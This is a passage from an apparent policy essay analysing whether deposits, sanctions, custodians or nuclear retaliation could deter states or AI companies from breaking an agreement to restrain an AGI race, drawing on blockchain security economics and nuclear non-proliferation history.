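States are much richer than companies, but most of their wealth is hard to hand over. China's State Administration of Foreign Exchange reported foreign reserves of about $3.2 trillion at the end of 2024, over four times the planned spending of the four technology firms. Reserves suit an escrow because they are easy to sell and states often hold them abroad, where other governments can freeze them, as they did with Russia's in 2022. But a central bank needs reserves to support its currency, so it couldn't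 lock all of them away. The United States holds far less foreign currency and would have to pledge something else, such as gold or chips.

National wealth is much larger. The Federal Reserve estimated the net worth of American households and non-profit organisations at about $169 trillion at the end of 2024. Much of this consists of homes, businesses and pension rights inside the United States, where no foreign custodian could take them. The government could pledge its own bonds, but a state that broke the agreement could also refuse to pay its bonds.

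Even a huge deposit might add little, by a rough calculation. The World Bank put China's output in 2024 at nearly $19 trillion. If the value of complying, C, were that income continuing for ever, discounted at 5% a year, it would be worth about $375 trillion, and China's entire foreign reserves would be less than 1% of it. With W at 2 and F at 0.8, staking all those reserves would raise the highest chance of winning at which the state still complies from 16.7% to 17.3%. The conversion is crude because the model measures what officials value, not dollars. Officials might mind losing the reserves far more than this implies, especially if the loss caused a financial crisis.

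### What AGI might be worth

Published estimates of the prize vary too widely for a custodian to use them to decide how much to demand. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell supposed that advanced AI could raise everyone to a comfortable standard of living. This would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Discounted at 5%, the extra income has a present value of about $13,500 trillion, more than 4,000 times China's reserves.

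This figure follows from an assumption and is not a forecast. A 10% discount rate would halve it, and a 20-year delay would cut it by over 60%. It also measures the benefit to humanity, but a defector is tempted by the share it could keep, and competition might pass most of the gain to customers. On the other hand, measures of output exclude the value of dominating other states, which may tempt a government most.

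By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. He considered automating only a limited set of tasks, so his estimate isn't a valuation of AGI and provides little evidence about more capable systems. Still, a defector wouldn't need to capture much of Russell's total for the prize to far exceed a deposit. One percent of it would be $135 trillion, about 42 times China's reserves.

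### Guards, police and courts

Most societies protect valuable things without requiring collateral of equal value. *Trust at Scale* (Budish 2025) explains why by comparing courts with Bitcoin, a payment network designed to work without them. Computers compete to add each new block of transactions to Bitcoin's shared record, about once every ten minutes, and the winner earns a reward. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same money twice.

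Budish's argument takes three steps, given here with simpler letters. Let n be the number of honest machines, k the cost of running one machine for one block, and b the reward for each block. Since anyone may join, machines enter until the reward only just covers their costs:

n × k = b

An attacker needs a times as many machines as the honest participants, with a greater than 1, for a period of t blocks. The network is safe if this costs more than V, the value of a successful attack:

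a × t × n × k > V

Replacing n × k with b gives the reward that the network must pay:

b > V / (a × t)

In Budish's main example, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks, so a × t is roughly 20. The network must then spend 5% of V, the value of an attack, every ten minutes, or 720% of V every day. The cost of security therefore rises in proportion to V. Protection against a $1 billion attack would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and protection against a $40 billion attack would cost about as much as the whole world produced in 2023.

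Budish compares this to a bank whose only protection is guards. A robber weighs the money in the vault against the cost of overpowering the guards, so the bank must always have enough guards to make the largest possible robbery unprofitable. An ordinary bank needs fewer, because its robbers must also overcome police reinforcements and risk prison. The same police can protect many banks as long as criminals don't attack them all at once, and the threat of prison deters crimes that courts would otherwise have to try. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, prisons and courts. Budish calculates that trust in American finance costs at most 0.1% of the value of transactions.

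An escrow avoids the worst of Bitcoin's problem because a defector loses the whole deposit, not just the running cost of an attack. Budish estimates that Bitcoin would be about 2,500 times cheaper to secure if attackers also lost their specialised machines. Collateral is also cheap to hold because it keeps earning a return. Budish cites evidence that the net cost is below 1% a year, so a $1 trillion deposit might cost its owner less than $10 billion annually. Finding enough to deposit is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost of holding it.

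But collateral depends on someone with the power to seize it, and Budish counts the legal system among its fixed costs. Ethereum's slashing rules are meant to replace that system with software. Even with a reliable communications network, they can guarantee punishment only if the attacker controls less than two-thirds of the deposits. An attacker with a larger share can withdraw its money before it is punished, because it in effect controls the process that decides on punishment.

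Courts are efficient because they deter many offences, each small compared with the power of the state. An AI agreement between great powers might have to deter only one offence, by an offender about as strong as those who would punish it. The closest parallel in Budish's paper is an invasion, in which the attacker must consider the soldiers at the border, the reinforcements behind them and a possible counter-attack. The threat of a counter-attack serves as a deterrent, as courts do, but other governments have to decide to launch one and may prefer not to.

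### Companies under a government, and states under none

A government can punish a breach with much more than the loss of a company's deposit. It can withdraw the company's licence to operate, if it requires one, seize its data centres, and prosecute the executives who ordered the breach, who could go to prison. Losing a licence would be especially serious for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to suppliers, because it would still owe that money after losing much of the income it needed to pay.

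In the model, ruin and a long prison sentence come close to a total stake. A total stake raised the limit on p from 0.17 to 0.50 when W was 2. China's reserves raised the limit by less than one percentage point. No court can imprison the leaders of a great power for breaking an AI agreement while they remain in power.

American companies have so far made promises without comparable penalties. Several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are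 due by January 31, 2027.

The accord doesn't appear to require a deposit or set an automatic penalty. A signatory that missed the December deadline might lose the goodwill of its customers and the administration, but someone would have to choose to act on the failure. It could face legal action if it falsely told investors that it had complied. The auditors could still be useful to a later escrow, because a custodian needs evidence of a breach before it can take a deposit.

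Congress could attach licences, fines and prison terms to similar promises, but officials might not use them against a company on the verge of a decisive advantage. If they expected their own country to share in the prize, they might protect the company instead, and it would then stand to lose only what other countries could take from it.

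## Have large stakes restrained states that wanted a large prize?

No past case closely matches an AI escrow. The nearest evidence comes from governments that risked heavy losses to get something they badly wanted, usually nuclear weapons. They stood to lose trade, foreign reserves or an ally's protection, which other governments could withhold, but none had placed a deposit with a custodian.

### Punishment without a veto

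On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world. Any country that secretly made a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants would face penalties fixed in advance. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the system was working.

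The Soviet government refused. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and insisted on keeping the veto. The Soviet position was understandable, since most UN members then sided with the United States, which would have kept its bombs while inspectors entered Soviet territory. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the two powers never agreed on it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

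The Baruch Plan never took effect, so we can't learn from it whether such a penalty deters. Its rejection shows that a state that is behind may reject an automatic penalty if the leader keeps its lead in the meantime. Abolishing the veto would have stopped a great power from blocking a Council vote to punish it, but other governments would still have had to carry out the punishment, possibly by going to war.

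In 1961, arms control negotiators were preoccupied with how to detect violations. That year, in an article titled "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery alone doesn't deter a state from violating an agreement. The state must also fear that it will lose more from the injured side's reaction than it gains from the violation. A government that discovers a violation may prefer to dispute the evidence or play it down, because responding is expensive and unpopular.

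Iklé asked what a violator would lose once caught. If the injured side merely resumes the activity it had given up, the violator loses only the benefits of the agreement and keeps any head start. An escrow is meant to add a further loss.

### Two allies that gave way

In the winter of 1974–75, a French diplomat told Iklé, then head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. These plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, Burr (2017) uses declassified records to trace how American officials responded to the Korean sale.

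South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, wanted a deterrent against North Korea because he doubted that the United States would keep protecting his country. In 1970 the Nixon administration had decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops. South Korea's ambassador argued that the French plant, which was supposedly for research, was too small for weapons. An American official replied that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

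Park had a lot to lose. Hersman and Peters, in *Nuclear U-Turns*, report that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger threatened to withdraw all American forces. The administration also hinted at economic pressure, which would have hurt because South Korea traded more with the United States than with any other country and owed it billions of dollars. A declassified memo held by the National Security Archive warned that the plant could undermine American support for the alliance, so some of the penalty might have followed even if the American president had wanted to avoid it. According to the CIA history summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December.

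The threatened penalty doesn't fully explain the outcome, because American officials also persuaded France and Canada not to supply the most sensitive equipment. A French official had already said that France wouldn't object to losing the sale if somebody reimbursed the manufacturer. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Park may also have wanted the bomb less than he let on, and a modest stake can deter a government that is partly bluffing. American officials suspected "an element of bluff", according to another memo in the National Security Archive, and some historians think he was holding out for compensation.

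The aftermath fits the model better than the success does. In March 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops anyway. Two months later the South Korean government said it would give up the bomb only if he changed his mind, and its scientists restarted work on weapons design. They slowed down after Carter reversed his decision in 1978. A stake deters only if its owner can keep it by complying, and for about a year South Korea seemed likely to lose much of its stake whatever it did.

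Taiwan's leaders wanted a bomb because China had tested one in 1964. They signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, in 1968 while starting a secret programme with an estimated cost of $140 million. In the 1970s American officials threatened to cut off all nuclear fuel, and hinted at a freeze on arms sales and a weaker commitment to defend the island. Taiwan gave in. According to Hersman and Peters, it had to dismantle its reprocessing facilities, return plutonium that the United States had supplied, convert its main research reactor and accept American control of its used fuel.

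The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing. In 1987 Taiwan began building new nuclear facilities. American intelligence soon found out, and Taiwan stopped in 1988 after another round of pressure. American officers thought it was then one or two years from being able to make a weapon. Both governments had resumed work after the United States weakened its commitment to them, although other things had changed too, and both backed down again.

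### Threats that nobody has to carry out

South Korea and Taiwan started seeking nuclear weapons without clearly knowing the penalty, and were caught by surprise. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that American threats became credible only in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws requiring sanctions against states that sought nuclear weapons. States that considered seeking them later could see the penalty in advance, and Miller argues that those with the most to lose never started.

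Lists of imposed sanctions understate how often sanctions work because of a *selection effect*. If a threat works, nobody carries it out, so these lists leave out the successful threats and consist mostly of states that had already decided the prize was worth the penalty. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five go ahead, and sanctions persuade one to stop. Counting only imposed sanctions would give a success rate of 20%, although the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

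Miller later counted 22 episodes in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear programme already under way, and the sanctions succeeded in three (14%). In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging speed limits by the number of speeding tickets, when the drivers who slow down never get one. Sanctions can still work after a programme has started if the government didn't expect them, as in South Korea and Taiwan, or if they hurt more than it expected. Fuhrmann says Miller's analysis of such cases helps explain why Iraq backed down, and why Iran did at least temporarily.

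The success rate of sanctions in general depends heavily on how researchers define success. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues, scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what was demanded, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. By that measure, the third edition finds 70 successes in 204 cases, or 34%. The rate is 51% for modest policy changes and about 30% for larger demands, as one would expect if targets gave up small prizes more readily than big ones.

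Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases. He counted a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demand and nothing else, such as military force, explained the concession better. Five of the 40 met this standard, or about 4% of all the cases. He thought force had settled 18 of the others.

A third dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, has more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005. It includes threats that nobody carried out, so it captures targets that backed down in time. But it still misses governments that never gave anyone a reason to threaten them, which are the successes Miller cares about most.

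Nicholas Miller's evidence that American threats deterred nuclear weapons programmes is necessarily indirect. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to his Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*. Over the same period, most countries also joined the NPT, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate limits on sales. Miller finds a similar pattern after accounting for NPT membership. Still, as Julia Macdonald notes in the same set of reviews, it is hard to separate the effect of American threats from that of the export limits, which are a form of denial.

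Andrew Coe's objection in those reviews matters more for AI. He argues that American policy worked partly because the Soviet Union cooperated. Each superpower chose not to arm its friends because the other would have armed its own. Under that arrangement two strong states restrained weaker ones, while an AI agreement between the United States and China would need each to accept limits on itself.

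### A state with little left to lose

Miller finds that since the late 1970s only insulated, inward-looking governments have pursued nuclear weapons. North Korea is the obvious example. Its interest goes back to the early 1960s. According to Brookings (2016), Kim Il Sung believed the Soviet Union had capitulated in the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that his country must rely on itself. He and his successors wanted security against an American attack so that their rule would survive.

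North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions that its leaders almost certainly expected. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first nuclear test in 2006 and extended them after later ones. By 2017 it had banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood, which had earned the country much of its foreign currency. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% that year and 4.1% the next.

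The sanctions took less from North Korea than they might have, because it already had little trade with the West and China kept its economy going. Complying also looked unattractive. The think tank CNAS (2019) notes that Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under crippling sanctions, and that the United States still overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. A threat of punishment deters only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment through restraint. In the model, a ruler who expects to be attacked even if he disarms puts a low value on complying (C), and no stake can make up for that low value.

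Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years in return for fuel and the promise of two reactors. It secretly began enriching uranium during that time, which CNAS says came after the United States had failed to keep its side of the bargain. The 1994 exchange of benefits still achieved more than later sanctions did.

### A penalty that no veto could stop

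The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal came closest to being an automatic penalty. It would restore UN sanctions without giving Russia or China a veto. Iran's leaders had known its terms since 2015.

The threat didn't keep Iran within the limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which deprived Iran of much of what it had gained by complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% purity, when the deal had allowed 3.67% and weapons typically need about 90%. Britain, France and Germany could have triggered the snapback at any point but held off for years, partly because they hoped to revive the deal. They didn't give notice until August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites and less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire. The Council failed to adopt a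 resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions returned at the end of September.

Iran hasn't given way since. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has said that could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors haven't been able to check the stock since June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

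Iran has faced bombing as well as sanctions, so not all of this can be put down to the failure of sanctions, and nobody can say how Iran would have responded to sanctions alone. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites came under attack again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran's government argues that nobody can expect normal inspections during an attack, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

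The case shows more clearly that a penalty can be hard to collect. Russia and China couldn't veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct their enforcement. They have refused to recognise the UN committee that oversees the sanctions, which has in effect stopped it from working (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). A week later they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor compliance (Press TV, *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia had used its veto to end a similar panel on North Korea in 2024. In June, Western and Arab governments were still urging every UN member to apply the restored sanctions in full (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026).

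The diplomats who designed the snapback made the decision to punish automatic, but they relied on nearly 200 governments to impose the punishment. A deposit held by a custodian is better in this respect because one party can carry out the forfeiture. Someone still has to declare the breach, though, and three governments that were entitled to do so waited for years.

### Money already in someone else's hands

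Russia's foreign reserves come closer to a deposit, because other countries controlled them. Four days after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments blocked the central bank's access to roughly $300 billion, about half of its reserves. Most of the blocked money was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

This is a weak test of deterrence. Western leaders had threatened severe sanctions before the invasion, but they hadn't announced a freeze on the reserves, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody had predicted it. Russian officials had expected some financial pressure, since they had spent years moving reserves out of dollars. But they left a great deal in euros, which suggests they didn't foresee a freeze on this scale. Nobody can know whether an explicit threat would have changed the decision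 to invade.

The $300 billion was also less than 1% of what Russia's economy was worth by the crude measure used earlier for China, which puts the value of its 2021 output of about $1.8 trillion at about $36 trillion. President Putin was seeking control over a neighbouring country of some 40 million people, and probably expected to get it quickly.

The freeze is a better test of pressure applied after the war began, because a frozen asset, unlike a destroyed one, gives its owner a reason to stop as long as he believes he might get it back. Russia still fought on for years. Its leaders had reason to doubt they would recover the money, though, since Western governments said they would hold it until Russia paid for the damage in Ukraine.

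In late 2026 the money was still frozen and neither side had secured it. Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). That month Russia's central bank challenged the EU rule that prevents it from recovering €200 billion, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). A Moscow court had already ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and in June The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reported that the company was suing to block the ruling.

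European governments have found it much harder to seize Russian assets than to freeze them. EU foreign ministers revived the idea of seizure in August, but accepted in their letter that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, 2026). In November, Euroclear's chief executive warned that a transfer could bankrupt the company. The sum involved was about €185 billion, more than 80% of Euroclear's balance sheet (Moskva 24, *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ*, 2026).

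An AI escrow could avoid some of this trouble. The owner would have agreed to the forfeiture terms, so its legal claim would be weaker, and the custodian could hold the deposit separately from its own business. But the owner could still retaliate against the custodian, and a large deposit would give it more reason to. Governments have also seen what can happen to reserves held abroad. According to the World Gold Council, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024. They had several motives, but no foreign custodian can seize gold in a country's own vaults, so a government that keeps its wealth there has less at stake.

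### From nuclear weapons to AI

South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence that the threat of a large enough loss can restrain a state that wants a large prize. But both had an unusual amount to lose, because each depended for its survival on a single protector, which was also the state making the threat. Neither the United States nor China depends on anyone in this way, so no other government could threaten either with a comparable loss. An escrow would have to create that dependence using assets that make up a small part of national wealth.

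A nuclear arsenal was also a smaller prize. It makes a country dangerous to attack, but it doesn't let that country dominate every rival. North Korea has the bomb and is still poor, isolated and wary of its neighbours. Other governments can keep sanctioning it, so in the model's terms the winner is penalised too. A large enough stake could therefore deter even a state certain of getting the bomb. If the winner of a race for AI could cancel its own penalty, no stake would deter a state certain to win.

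Both differences make the nuclear successes poor grounds for confidence about AI. The failures are somewhat better evidence, because a government willing to accept long isolation for security would presumably accept at least as much for dominance. But North Korea had little to lose compared with a rich trading nation, so its choice doesn't show that every government would do the same.

The American monopoly from 1945 to 1949 was the closest any country has come to a decisive lead in nuclear weapons. Even then, the United States couldn't get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or stop it from building its own bomb.

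## Can a penalty still be collected from a defector who has won?

The model used so far assumes that a defector who wins forfeits nothing. That is too strict for a winner whom other states can still punish, as they do North Korea. So let s be the chance that a winner loses the stake anyway. On average a breach is then worth

p(W − sL) + (1 − p)(F − qL)

and the stake needed to deter it becomes

L ≥ [pW + (1 − p)F − C] / [(1 − p)q + ps]

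Setting s to zero gives the earlier formula. In the example with W = 2 and p = 0.6, the required stake was 1.30, but the party had only 0.8 to pledge. A stake of 0.8 is enough if the custodian has at least a 42% chance of collecting from a winner (s ≥ 0.42).

### What a winner could seize, replace or ignore

A deposit abroad is out of its owner's reach only while the host country can refuse to return it. A state that dominated the world could demand its gold back, and the host might give in within days rather than risk that state's anger over property that never belonged to the host.

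The winner might not even ask for its collateral back. If it can replace what it forfeited, it loses only the use of those assets in the meantime. Suppose the custodian destroys $100 billion of AI chips and the winner can make better ones within two years. The winner has lost two years' use of the old chips, which would have been out of date by then anyway.

A winner would need longer to replace physical goods than to threaten people, though. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Even if an AI has a brilliant idea for a weapon, building it still takes factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions that people and organisations disagree about. A winner might have better ideas than its rivals for years before it could produce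 more than they do.

How well a chip lock works depends on who holds its keys. If the lock shuts chips down on a remote order, the defector can try to block the order by disconnecting the chips from outside networks. If the chips need fresh permission every few weeks, they stop unless the defector obtains a key. An American government that broke the agreement could order Nvidia, the American company that leads in AI chip design, to hand over any key it held, while a Chinese government would have to steal one. The defector could also build chips without locks, but that is slower because it takes factories. Either kind of lock hurts a winner only while the winner needs the locked chips.

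Sanctions need other states that are able and willing to refuse trade. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage proposes that governments respond to violations of AI safety standards with tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans or a full embargo, preferably acting together. Brundage would also reward compliance with early access to the commercial benefits of AI, but after a decisive victory the winner would control most of those benefits. A government that joined an embargo might be giving up new medicines and cheap goods to punish a state it could no longer influence. The winner could break up the coalition by offering those products to the first member to leave. Sanctions would hurt most in the first year or two, when the winner still imported fuel, machinery and chips. The winner couldn't cancel them by seizing one building, as it could with a deposit.

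### When offenders control the punishment

Blockchain researchers have studied this problem more precisely than anyone else, because software imposes their penalties and the offenders help to run that software. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when a network can penalize an attacker without hurting everyone else. It considers attacks that make the shared record contradict itself, for example by letting someone spend the same money twice.

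Bitcoin's supporters have relied on what Budish and colleagues call "scorched earth" punishment. An attack might crash the currency, or the community might respond by changing the puzzle that Bitcoin's specialised machines solve, which would make the attacker's machines worthless. Either outcome would also ruin honest participants. Budish and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", which a network has if every attack costs the attacker something even when the currency keeps its value and honest participants lose nothing.

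Confiscating deposits can achieve this, but only if the network can do several things while under attack. It needs proof that identifies at least some of the culprits. Honest participants have to receive the proof before the culprits can cash out. They must then agree on a corrected record in which the culprits' deposits are gone, even though the culprits are still taking part and trying to stop them. Whether all this is possible depends on how much the attacker controls and how well the honest participants can communicate:

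| Conditions | Share of resources at which an attacker can escape |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive reliably, but honest participants are sometimes offline | One half |
| Honest participants are always online, but messages may face delays of unknown length | One third |
| Honest participants are always online, and messages arrive within a known time | Two thirds |

The first result can be explained with two groups of equal size that keep separate records, each claiming to have heard nothing from the other. One group is honest and the other is lying. When they finally exchange records, a newcomer can't tell which is which, so any rule that punishes the liars would punish honest people if the roles were reversed. In the second row, the attackers can sell everything before the honest participants discover the contradiction, so even scorched-earth punishment comes too late.

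*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) analyses a setting in which some participants will cheat whenever it pays, and none of them knows in advance how many others will. It proves that if there are enough of these participants to decide which penalties take effect, cheating together is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by acting differently alone. This holds for any positive gain, however small compared with the deposits, so in this idealised setting, raising the deposit from $100 to $100 billion would not deter the group any better.

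Their explanation is that "the enforcer is the defendant". Ordinary collateral works because the bank, not the borrower, seizes it. Under purely automatic slashing, there is nothing to punish before a powerful enough group forms, and afterwards the group can block its own punishment. In the formula above, q and s are then both zero, so L is multiplied by zero and its size makes no difference.

Chung and Liu-Zhang's result applies only to a group with more power than it would need to break the network's rules. Their model leaves out transaction fees and any fall in the currency's price, which might punish the attackers anyway. They also accept that slashing is useful against careless participants, who often lose money by running two copies of their software with the same key. The proof covers only penalties that the network's own software carries out, not those imposed by courts or other outside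 authorities, which may be the only effective remedy after such an attack.

The order of events is also different in a race for AI. In the blockchain case, the group controls enforcement before it breaks any rule. A state has to break the agreement first, then work for months or years while other governments can still punish it. So the theorem applies to the state after it has won, and leaves open whether anyone could act sooner.

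### Keeping the stake out of the winner's hands

An outside custodian is the obvious answer to Chung and Liu-Zhang. This works well against a company, because a government can act as the custodian and is much stronger than the company. It also works against a state that has gained a useful lead but still depends on others. It doesn't work against a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because by definition nobody is outside that state's power.

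The parties could instead spread the stake over many holders, which would make a winner's loss more predictable but no larger on average. Suppose each of ten custodians holds a tenth of the deposit and has an 80% chance of giving in to a winner. The winner then loses 20% of the deposit on average, the same as if one such custodian held all of it.

The decision rule matters more. If all ten custodians must consent to release the deposit, and they give in independently, the winner recovers it only about 11% of the time. That would put s at 0.89, far above the 0.42 needed earlier. But one stubborn or corrupt custodian could then also withhold the deposit from a state that had complied. If each had a 2% chance of doing so, a compliant state would face an 18% chance of not getting its deposit back. Budish and colleagues find a similar trade-off in blockchains. A network can punish attackers who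 hold up to nearly 90% of the deposits, but only if its designers accept that a hostile 10% could halt it.

The weak assumption is that the custodians would fail independently. Ten custodians might each resist bribery or a lawsuit, but a winner that could overwhelm one could probably overwhelm them all. Joint control is also easier with a digital key, which a custodian can split into parts, than with gold in a vault.

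If the penalty is imposed before the defector wins, no one has to overpower a winner to collect it. Patell and Guest suggest destroying the deposit at the first sign of a breach, which would make s roughly equal to the chance that the custodian acts in time. Before the project succeeded, inspectors would have to find the breach, someone would have to declare it, and the custodian would have to act. The European governments that could have triggered the snapback against Iran took years just to declare a breach.

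The defector also mustn't be able to withdraw its stake in the meantime. Ethereum makes participants wait before they can take their deposits out, and Budish and colleagues' results justify a delay about as long as honest participants would need to contact one another in an emergency, perhaps days or weeks. An AI agreement would need a much longer delay. If a project could stay hidden for 18 months, a state that gave notice that it was leaving should wait at least that long for its money. Otherwise it could start the project, give notice and collect the deposit before anyone found out.

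Destroying the stake rather than transferring it also leaves the winner no reason to attack the custodian. If a custodian sank a state's gold in the deep ocean, other owners of gold would lose nothing and might gain slightly. But destroying a large stock of AI chips would also hurt the businesses that rented them, so the other parties might be reluctant to trigger it. A winner can also replace gold or chips in time. To deter a party that expects to be able to buy or build almost anything, the custodian would have to hold something that party couldn't replace, as ancient kings did when they held each other's children hostage.

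### The largest penalty in existence

Nuclear retaliation can kill most of a country's people and destroy its government, which would leave the defector worse off than losing all its property. In the model, that puts the defector below zero, which losing a stake cannot do.

To see how much difference this makes, take a state that is certain to win. If x is the chance that retaliation follows, and retaliation leaves the state at −D, the breach doesn't pay as long as

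x ≥ (W − C) / (W + D)

With C at 1, the chance of retaliation has to be at least:

| Outcome for the winner after retaliation | W = 2 | W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (loses everything it could pledge) | 50% | 90% |
| −10 | 8% | 45% |
| −90 | 1% | 9% |

The values of D are only illustrations, and the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Unlike any deposit, a terrible enough penalty outweighs a very large prize even when the chance of suffering it is small and the state is sure to win the race.

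Some of this retaliation is close to automatic. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe arrangements meant to outlast a country's leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, meant to trigger retaliation if it detected that the national command was gone. A winner couldn't cancel either arrangement by capturing or killing the government.

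Nobody would believe a threat to launch nuclear weapons over a secret training run, since launching would bring the same destruction on the country that did it. To explain what nuclear weapons can credibly protect, Fearon compares a conflict between great powers without them to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins even if it cares less about the result. With nuclear weapons, the conflict resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more has an advantage. Kim Jong Un would accept a very high risk of nuclear war to stay in power, but a government is unlikely to accept much risk for another country's gold.

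So nuclear retaliation is a poor way to punish the breach, but it may stop the winner from conquering a nuclear-armed rival afterwards. In the model, that lowers W, the value of winning, because the winner can no longer achieve total domination. The winner could still gain a great deal of power, though. Hendrycks and colleagues describe weapons that fall short of nuclear dominance, including a new generation of drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. A state with a monopoly on those could probably take its deposit back from Switzerland without anyone firing a missile.

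### Could AI defeat a second strike?

All of this assumes that a country can still retaliate after absorbing an attack, which strategists call having a *second strike*. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that a country that fell behind in AI could probably still retaliate, contrary to the assumption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

They consider three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying every weapon at once, disabling the network that passes on the order to fire, and shooting down the missiles. Submarines are the main obstacle to destroying every weapon. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint readings from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could jam the signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.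 A single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could still lose its cities. Winter-Levy thinks AI is better suited to finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, because this means searching huge numbers of images for a known pattern. Even then, the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads.

Missile defence looks harder still. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Winter-Levy is least sure about cyberattacks on command networks, which might at least delay a response. But the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network, because that might look like the start of a war.

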